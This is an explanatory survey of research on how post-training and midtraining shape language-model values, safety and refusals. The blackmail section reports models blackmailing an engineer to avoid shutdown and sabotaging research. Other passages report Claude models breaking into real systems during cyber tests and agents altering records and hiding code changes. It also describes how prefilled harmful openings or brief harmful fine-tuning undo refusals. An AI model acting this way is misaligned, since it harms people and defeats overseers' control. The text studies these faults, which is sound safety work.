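Anthropic used RLHF to train for harmlessness directly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and judged the responses by how harmful they were. By contrast, harmful requests were scarce in InstructGPT's data because its labellers had mostly ranked answers to prompts sent by customers.

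The company then trained some models on the helpfulness data alone and others on both sets. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that both groups of models became better at following instructions, but those trained on both sets were significantly more harmless. RLHF produces the behavior that the comparisons reward, and the contrast with InstructGPT suggests that it has no particular tendency to make a model safe. A model that has learned only to be helpful will also help people with bad intentions. *Constitutional AI* started with purely helpful models and used an AI model's judgments, guided by written principles, to make them harmless.

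Bai and colleagues also trained new reward models and assistants about once a week, using fresh human feedback. This addresses a weakness of fixed datasets. As an assistant improves, it gives answers unlike those in the original comparisons, and its reward model hasn't been trained on human judgments of such answers.

Ouyang and colleagues had found an alignment tax, but Bai and colleagues report that their training improved performance on almost all the standard language tests they used and was compatible with specialised training in programming and summarising. RLHF therefore does not always cause a loss of ability. The two projects used different base models, data and tests, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

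During training, Bai and colleagues noticed that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain in reward thus meant moving about four times as far, as KL measures distance. The formula for the ideal result predicts this pattern for small changes. Let V be the variance of the reward across the starting model's answers. When β is large, training raises the average reward by about V/β, and the KL divergence is about V/(2β²). Combining the two gives:

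gain in reward ≈ √(2V × KL)

If all the starting model's answers are equally good, V is zero and there are no better answers to select. In the example with three answers, V is 0.84 for the base model that gives good answers 10% of the time and 0.28 for the one that gives them 1% of the time. For the same small KL divergence, the first model gains about 1.7 times as much reward as the second.

### Post-training in 2026

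By 2026, AI agents could do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), compliance with jailbreaks, power-seeking and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the score to choose what to try next.

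The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that left any benchmark unchanged therefore scored zero, so the agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest. Methods that significantly damaged general ability did not count. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

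For all ten faults, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The methods the researchers selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost all of them reduced the fault in simulated conversations designed to bring it out. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so other fine-tuning that targets a single test may have the same problem.

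The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven, as the researchers acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. The experiment is better evidence that post-training can substantially reduce a fault once somebody has built good tests for it than that agents have better ideas than people.

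Faults that nobody has thought to measure are harder to deal with, and the largest developers still find new problems in finished assistants. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were intentionally run without their cyber safeguards, and a mistake in another company's test environment had given them access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Unlike GPT-3, which typically failed by ignoring the task, these models pursued it too single-mindedly.

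Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low, partly because the company considers it "somewhat unlikely" that its training processes produced severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally. The company is more confident of this when it also considers other evidence, including tests of the finished models and experience with earlier ones. The report also argues that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities.

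The evaluation group METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. If METR is right about why the risk was low, more capable models will need better alignment training, or better evidence that the existing kind works, to stay as safe.

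## How much of the base model survives fine-tuning?

Early in a training run, fine-tuning can already change the opinions a model expresses. It is less reliable in situations that the fine-tuning data did not cover, where the model may behave much as its base model would have. The base model can also influence the fine-tuning, because developers usually build reward models from language models.

### Reward models inherit preferences

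Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Their method, exhaustive token search, has a reward model score each token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and then ranks the tokens by score. In an earlier study with this method, the choice of base model explained over a quarter of the variance in how the rankings differed. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

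To measure the difference more precisely, Christian and colleagues scored words from a psychologists' dictionary of agency and communion, using 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and ranked communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

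The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The preference is also relative. The Llama reward models' ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five communion words and no agency words for Gemma.

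The same difference appears in the word probabilities of the instruction-tuned models and of the base models they were trained from. Christian and colleagues compared instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of many sizes. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model gave "Freedom" a higher probability relative to "Love" than the Gemma model did. The gap generally grew with model size.

They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma assistant, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the gap. That was not enough for reward models built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than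 630,000 comparisons, but that team's method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities and may also preserve its biases.

If a reward model has inherited preferences from its own pre-training, weakening the KL penalty in RLHF will not remove them.

However, Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, tokeniser and training method as well as data, so the comparison can't show that the choice of text caused the difference. The reward models were also built from assistants that their developers had already post-trained, which may have strengthened a difference present in the base models. A preference for the word "Freedom" is only indirect evidence of how an assistant would act when freedom conflicts with loyalty to a friend.

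### Whose opinions did early assistants express?

Fine-tuning was already changing models' opinions in the GPT-3 era. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, the score was:

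1 − W/(N − 1)

N is the number of answers on the scale, and W is the average distance, in steps along the scale, that probability must move to make the two distributions match. For example, if everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and the model always chooses the next of four options, W is 1 and the score is 0.67. These are the average scores for GPT-3 (called davinci) and text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF:

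| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base models matched moderate and lower-income people best, while OpenAI's fine-tuned models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthier people. But the fine-tuned text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table worse than the base model davinci did. It typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, whereas people within any group disagree. On contentious topics, it tended to give the most common answer among liberals and moderates, losing the range of opinion that the base model had kept.

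The groups that OpenAI's models matched best resemble the young, educated labellers who trained InstructGPT. Santurkar and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data and workers it used for its commercial models. AI21's fine-tuned model stayed close to the base models, so fine-tuning does not always have this effect. The gaps between groups are small, and multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model would say in conversation.

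### Which stage of post-training sets a model's opinions?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through post-training. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models during training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, hardly changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. The models were copying their data, since about 72% of the relevant examples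 in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference training: PPO, DPO and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which understates some of them. On climate change, SimPO raised support by 27 points and PPO by 20, both larger shifts than Alpaca produced on immigration. DPO raised it by only one point.

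Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally smaller changes to common datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers differ much more in style than in opinion. To test this, they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO increased the model's support by 53 points. PPO still had almost no effect at its usual settings, but it changed opinions more when they weakened the KL penalty, as the RLHF formula predicts. They did not try to measure how much of the models' values came from pre-training.

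Liu and colleagues found a similar difference between methods when they tried to remove an opinion. They used supervised fine-tuning to give copies of Llama 3.1 8B political leanings ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on a nearly even mixture of Republican and Democratic data, could return any of these copies to neutral. After DPO on balanced data, most of the original leaning remained. Some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, could not restore balance with any mixture. GRPO compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt, so it provides little training signal if the model gives the same answer every time.

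The experiment shows that, with some training methods, a model can keep an earlier preference even after training on perfectly balanced data. These leanings came from fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show how hard it would be to remove a leaning learned from trillions of tokens of web text.

Some evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning also matters most for safety in a large commercial model. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared production versions of Gemini with versions that had only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The two scored very similarly on tests of refusals, misaligned choices and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers had not expected this, and they don't claim that it holds for other companies' models. Readers of the post asked how much of the result came from pre-training, which can't be determined from this comparison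 because both versions had the same pre-training. One reader also suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety might simply be weak.

Whether a trait survives fine-tuning may depend on the kind of trait. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In every base model, it found separate internal directions for five kinds of moral concern, including care and fairness. Post-training strengthened or weakened some of these directions but did not create them.

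*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found much less continuity in which judgments a model abandons when a user states an opposing opinion. On a scale where the finished model's pattern of abandoned judgments scores 1, the median score for 29 base models was 0.03. Some models came to give in more overall, and others less. The two results are compatible if post-training mostly keeps a base model's moral concepts but changes when the model acts on them.

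### Refusals a few tokens deep

Safety training can change how a model begins its responses while leaving much of the base model's behaviour in place. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

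The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%. The same words reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, so a developer can make a base model look much safer just by making it likely to begin with a refusal.

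Qi and colleagues found evidence that safety training had largely changed only the first few tokens of a model's answers. They compared the base and chat models' predictions at each token of a harmful answer, and the differences were largest in those first few tokens. Once an answer had started without a refusal, the chat models continued more like their base models. When the answer already began with enough harmful tokens, the rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero to over 50%.

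The training data helps explain this, because people who write example responses do not begin by helping with a crime and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse immediately rarely produces a harmful opening, so the reward model rarely penalises what would follow. Fine-tuning can also reverse the change quickly. After six updates on a set of 100 harmful examples, the Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most at the start of the answer.

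Developers can make the effect of post-training deeper. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, which made it more resistant to several kinds of attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) organised preference training into stages. This method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. Shallow refusals therefore result at least partly from how developers train models, not from a fixed limit on what post-training can change. Values may also be more durable than refusals, as they were in Minder and colleagues' experiments with reflections in pre-training text.

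### Do models spring back towards pre-training?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general reason why alignment is fragile. They treat a language model as a way of compressing data, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Pre-training text vastly outweighs alignment data, so a model with limited capacity does best overall by keeping its fit to the pre-training text. When a small amount of new training disturbs the model, their theory gives this relationship for each earlier dataset i:

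size of dataset i × change in KL divergence from dataset i ≈ constant

If the pre-training data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model should drift 10,000 times further from the alignment data than from the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less.

The theorem assumes that the model trained on all the data together and that the data follows a particular statistical distribution. In practice, developers train in stages, and recent text can have much more influence than its size suggests. The exact ratio is therefore a poor guide to real models, even if the direction is right.

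Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they saved three copies of a model at successive points in supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers and vice versa. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. They take this as evidence that models resist alignment. But a later copy has already passed through the earlier copy's state, which could make the earlier answers easier to learn even if pre-training has no special influence.

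In the other test, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe or cheerful text, followed by up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or cheerful examples started out better, but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. The initial decline was faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pre-trained on more text.

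This result is more interesting because it suggests that more alignment training of the same kind can make a model less robust. It is weaker evidence that the models were returning to their base state, because training on unsafe examples would make a model less safe regardless of its earlier training, and Ji and colleagues measured the quality of the answers, not their distance from the base model's. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples, and argues that the examples furthest from the aligned model's predictions contribute most to the return to the base state.

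Further training does not always return a model to its earlier behavior. The misalignment rates of Tice and colleagues' finished models mostly held steady through further training on multiple-choice questions and code.

### Why did Claude blackmail people?

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI agents faced fictional dilemmas at work. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause and considered three explanations:

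- Anthropic's training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour had accidentally rewarded such actions.
- Training in other skills had taught bad habits that spread to these situations.
- The safety training had a gap, so the model fell back on what pre-training had taught it to expect from an AI.

They concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That training had worked for chatbots, but the blackmail test gave the model a goal, access to email and a reason to fear replacement. In their view, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might.

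In a test scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had partly tied good behaviour to a character called Claude and had less effect on the model's predictions about how other AIs behave. But the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, so the name can't explain the whole problem. Kutasov and colleagues also found that newer models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

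They next tried to change those expectations directly. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. After fine-tuning on the same general chats as a comparison model, it misbehaved significantly less than that model, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

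The benefit also lasted through further training. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents, and gave them all reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned were still better aligned afterward.

### Actions and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also compared different kinds of fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

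| Additional fine-tuning data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations like those in the tests (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss ethics and values | 3% |
| A larger set of those answers (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

Every example behind the 15% result showed an AI doing the right thing in a situation very close to the test, yet the improvement was modest. Adding the reasons worked much better. The advice data was the most efficient, even though in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI takes no action. The quality of this data mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19%.

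The researchers also tried using the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to select the 30 million tokens of examples. This worked even less well than selecting examples where the AI resisted temptation. They think the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging what an agent should do in such situations. If so, a reward model can share the weaknesses of the assistant it is supposed to correct.

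A model that rarely misbehaves in the tests may still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

### Was pre-training really the cause?

The evidence for a gap in safety training is good. Besides the results from different data, Kutasov and colleagues found that the model's behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster when they added descriptions of tools to some of the chats used in reinforcement learning, even though the model never needed the tools. It is less certain that pre-training filled the gap. Documents about good AIs can reduce blackmail whatever caused it, and Kutasov and colleagues did not remove science fiction from the pre-training data to see whether the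 behaviour disappeared.

The researchers ruled out the other two explanations mainly because alignment improved during reinforcement learning, even in the model without the constitution documents. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, adds that a scaled-down version of post-training slightly reduced the misalignment rate before it levelled off. These results are reasonable evidence that the safety training did not reward blackmail. But both experiments focused on alignment data, so they provide little evidence about whether training in coding or other skills contributed to the misalignment.

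Research on Gemini points to another possible cause, the source of the answers used in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) describes fine-tuning the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, each time with answers from a different source. The model blackmailed people when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the behaviour did not persist when they came from Kimi, GLM or the data used to train Olmo 3. The base model and the prompts were the same each time, so pre-training alone had not determined the behaviour.

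Most of the effect seemed to come from role-play. Only 540 of the prompts led to role-playing answers, but training on Gemini's answers to these and Olmo's answers to the rest was enough to cause blackmail, while the reverse prevented it. Deleting the role-play prompts had almost no effect, perhaps because milder examples of the same habit remained in the other answers. Ability may also explain part of the difference, since models trained on Olmo's answers were slightly less likely to notice that blackmail was possible.

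The two companies studied different models, so both could be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's tendency to role-play may have come from pre-training, and fine-tuning on its answers would then pass the trait to a new model. Kutasov and colleagues did not try answers from other companies' models, so they can't rule out that Claude 4 had learned the behaviour from an earlier model's answers. In both cases, whether the behaviour survived depended on the content of the fine-tuning data.

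Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmail anyone in the original test. A later Anthropic post describes agents in other simulated workplaces altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. One would expect such failures if safety training works mainly in situations like those it covers, but the examples do not show whether the behaviour came from pre-training.

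## Do values taught between pre-training and fine-tuning hold up?

Training on the constitution documents that reduced blackmail in Anthropic's tests is an example of alignment midtraining. After pre-training, a developer trains the base model on documents about how an AI should behave, then teaches it to be an assistant. The documents resemble news stories, memos or forum threads rather than chats. Tests in 2026 gave conflicting results. In some, the documents determined which values a model learned from later fine-tuning. In others, their effect weakened in unfamiliar situations, or a few contrary examples reversed it.

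### Why developers prefer midtraining

To find out how a change to pre-training data affects the finished assistant, a developer has to repeat both pre-training and post-training. Midtraining starts from an existing base model and needs far less text. The experiments below used between one million and a few hundred million tokens of documents, compared with trillions in a full pre-training run. OpenAI chose to study midtraining because its risks are easier to check in advance, which makes developers more likely to adopt it. However, Minder and colleagues' results suggest that values may need to be present earlier in training.

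Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that each new version of the documents is expensive to test, because the model must still go through post-training afterwards. Researchers often avoid this expense by training a finished assistant on the documents, but that can damage the assistant. When Nutter and colleagues did this to Qwen3-14B with documents that mentioned invented companies, the model also assigned higher probabilities to other fictional things being real. For Harry Potter, the probability rose from 1% to 55%.

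Their alternative, grafting, trains the base model on the documents and adds the resulting change in its parameters, Δ, to the finished assistant:

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + (θ_post − θ_base) + Δ

The right-hand side adds the changes from post-training and from the documents to the base model. This approximates midtraining followed by post-training, although in a real sequence the change from post-training would depend on the change from midtraining. Grafting lowered the Harry Potter figure to 25%. With Llama 3.3 70B, however, grafted models showed the intended behaviour much less strongly than directly trained ones, scoring 42.5 out of 100 against 74.6.

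Most midtraining also includes some general text alongside the new material. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses this to distinguish it from continued pre-training, which uses only the new material and can damage general ability. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that a team working on Gemini 3 Flash spent weeks on failed attempts at midtraining, which often severely damaged the model's abilities. The team suspects that starting from a pre-trained model instead of a finished one helped to solve the problem.

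### Model Spec Midtraining

A model spec sets out how a developer wants its model to behave, as Anthropic's constitution does for Claude. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tuned them on examples of the desired behaviour.

Google DeepMind adapted this method, as did Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their accounts suggest the following procedure:

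1. Split the spec into separate rules or values.
2. Plan documents of many kinds for each one, such as blog posts, emails and research papers.
3. Have a language model write each document, showing what an AI did and why.
4. Have a model criticise the draft and rewrite it.
5. Discard documents that are unrealistic, inaccurate or repetitive.

Repetition is easy to miss because each document can look reasonable on its own. Google DeepMind found that many of its early documents had a character who criticised Gemini, then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. The team thinks this pattern gave the model a muddled signal.

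In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, the other to a liking for American culture. The researchers trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec then favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

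Bayes' rule gives one way to understand this. For two possible values A and B:

odds of A over B after fine-tuning = odds before × p(examples | A) / p(examples | B)

The cheese examples are about equally likely under either value, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds stay close to where the documents set them. This doesn't explain why Li and colleagues found that the documents had less effect without the cheese examples. Fine-tuning on those examples seems to have also strengthened the value.

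Baines and colleagues tested that combined effect on six models. If T is how strongly a model expresses a value, the measure is:

T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

A positive result means that the two kinds of training had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Of the twelve results, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama scored 16 points for the American value and −4 for affordability. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to recreate some of the materials, while Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. Still, the cheese result appears to depend a good deal on the model.

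### Fewer harmful actions by agents

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, self-preservation. Their spec explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations, each with one question and one answer. The test, like Anthropic's blackmail scenario, gave an email agent information that it might be replaced and the chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

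The table gives the rate of harmful actions that Li and colleagues reported, followed by the rate that Baines and colleagues measured with the same released models:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 68% / 67% | 54% / 51% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% / 48% | 14% / 14% |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% / 3% | 7% / 11% |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, fine-tuning alone produced most of the improvement, and the documents added only about three points in the second set of measurements. Both models were already assistants before being trained on the documents, so this experiment does not strictly test midtraining on a base model.

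Training on 41 million tokens of the documents also let Qwen2.5 reach a given misalignment rate with about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data. But when Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, Qwen3's misalignment rate came close to zero with or without the documents. They acknowledge that the method may add little to a model that receives extensive reasoning training.

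### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

OpenAI tested midtraining before much heavier post-training. It made three versions of a pre-trained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and the third skipped this stage. The documents about aligned AI came from those Tice and colleagues had used to lower misalignment in a small base model from 45% to 9%. Each set had about 340 million tokens, with no general text mixed in.

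All three versions then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents. The finished models performed about equally well on tests of science and programming.

On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice scenarios, the aligned-AI version did best of the three and the misaligned-AI version did worst, as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. They were smaller still on the scenarios without matching documents.

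The order did not hold across seven tests in chat form, which included tests of deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's model spec. The aligned-AI and misaligned-AI versions scored similarly on five. The aligned-AI version did better on blackmail, and the misaligned-AI version did better on concern for people's long-term welfare. Both scored at least as well on every test as the version trained on neither set.

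Reading about badly behaved AI sometimes made the model behave better. OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may make alignment more prominent in what the model has learned, which could help it acquire good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This resembles the finding that some 4chan text made a model easier to detoxify. However, models that have read many stories about AI safety may simply be better at recognising a safety test, a possibility the researchers did not check.

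The three versions' average scores did not differ significantly on tests of agents, which included tests for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding tasks. The aligned-AI version did best on two tests, including one about falsifying logs, but worst on one about checking long documents.

### The Charter and the Coin

Baines and colleagues wanted to know what happens when fine-tuning is imperfect. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews. A clerk can have either of two motives:

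- Under the Charter, a crew must have enough skill, fewer than three voyages that week and any required specialty. Among those that qualify, priority goes to the crew with the fewest voyages that year, with three further rules to break ties. Cost plays no part.
- Under the Coin motive, the voyage goes to the crew with the lowest total price.

The researchers trained base models on documents about clerks with one motive or the other, and trained control models on general text alone. All the models then received the same basic instruction-tuning, followed by 8,192 example assignments. In the standard set of examples, both motives led to the same crew, so the answers were consistent with either. In the test, the two motives led to different crews, and the Charter's choice cost about one and a half times as much on average.

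The effect seen in the cheese experiment also appeared in the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters. After neutral fine-tuning, the version trained on Charter documents chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time, compared with 37% for the control version.

Then Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk chose the cheaper crew over the Charter's. The rate fell from 90% to 13%, even though the model had been trained on 47,633 documents about the Charter, four times each.

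The Bayesian formula helps explain why so few examples can matter. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well and leave the odds unchanged, so the 164 contain all the evidence about which motive is right. If each were twice as likely under the Coin motive, together they would multiply the odds in its favour by 2^164, or more than 10^49. Real training is much less efficient, and the observed odds of a Charter choice over a Coin choice fell only about 80-fold, from 90:7 to 13:82. But if a model used such evidence fully, no realistic number of documents could outweigh it.

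The reverse experiment was less clear-cut. Documents about the Coin motive led GLM to choose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 164 Charter examples reduced this to 46%. After those examples, GLM chose the Charter's crew only 38% of the time, although Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversed in both directions. The control model, given the same examples, chose the Charter's crew 77% of the time, so the Coin documents still had a large effect.

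The change did not show in conversation. The Charter model trained on 164 Coin examples knew the rules, recited them and claimed to value rules over profit about as much as the one trained on neutral examples. In a similar experiment with Gemma 3 27B, reminding the model to follow the Charter did not significantly help unless the prompt listed the rules. Google DeepMind had also found that its early midtrained models could state the intended values but did not reliably act on them.

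### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates

Developers hope that midtraining will cover situations missing from their fine-tuning data. Baines and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning examples that left out two of the Charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. The midtraining documents still covered all seven, and this time every fine-tuning example followed the Charter.

Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the two rules that were not demonstrated, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. Despite this improvement, neither model learned these two rules reliably, since GLM still broke them about half the time and Gemma did so more often.

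Even this improvement came partly from worked examples in the documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that demonstrated the two rules with ones that only described them, the improvement shrank in both models. This is a problem for the most ambitious use of midtraining, teaching behaviour that nobody can demonstrate.

A similar weakness appeared with Python 4, a fictional programming language in which, for example, every line ends in two semicolons. Four of its rules were in both the documents and the fine-tuning examples, and four were only in the documents. Before fine-tuning on code, the GLM version trained on the most Python 4 text used the document-only rules 75% of the time when a problem called for them. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples that left those rules out, the rate was 50%. In the smallest model, it dropped from 48% to 9%. The models' coding success rose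 during fine-tuning because they found ways to solve the problems without those rules.

### Replacing examples with rewards

Baines and colleagues also replaced the neutral examples with reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignments. They used a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and added the Charter training by grafting. They report that after supervised fine-tuning, the documents increased Charter choices by 34 points over the control, but their detailed results give a smaller increase, from 20% to 40%. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points, and both versions usually chose the cheaper crew.

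When the model could reason before answering, the documents gave it a moderate advantage, which declined slightly over 256 steps of training. The model often used ideas from the Charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting the documents word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. It is unclear whether the model had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

Reinforcement learning did not always weaken what the documents had taught. In the Python 4 world, one grafted model used the missing rules more often as training went on, but its use of them levelled off at about 20%, compared with over 70% for the demonstrated rules. Most versions in these experiments come from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods than the public ones copied in these experiments.

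### Does fine-tuning agree with the documents?

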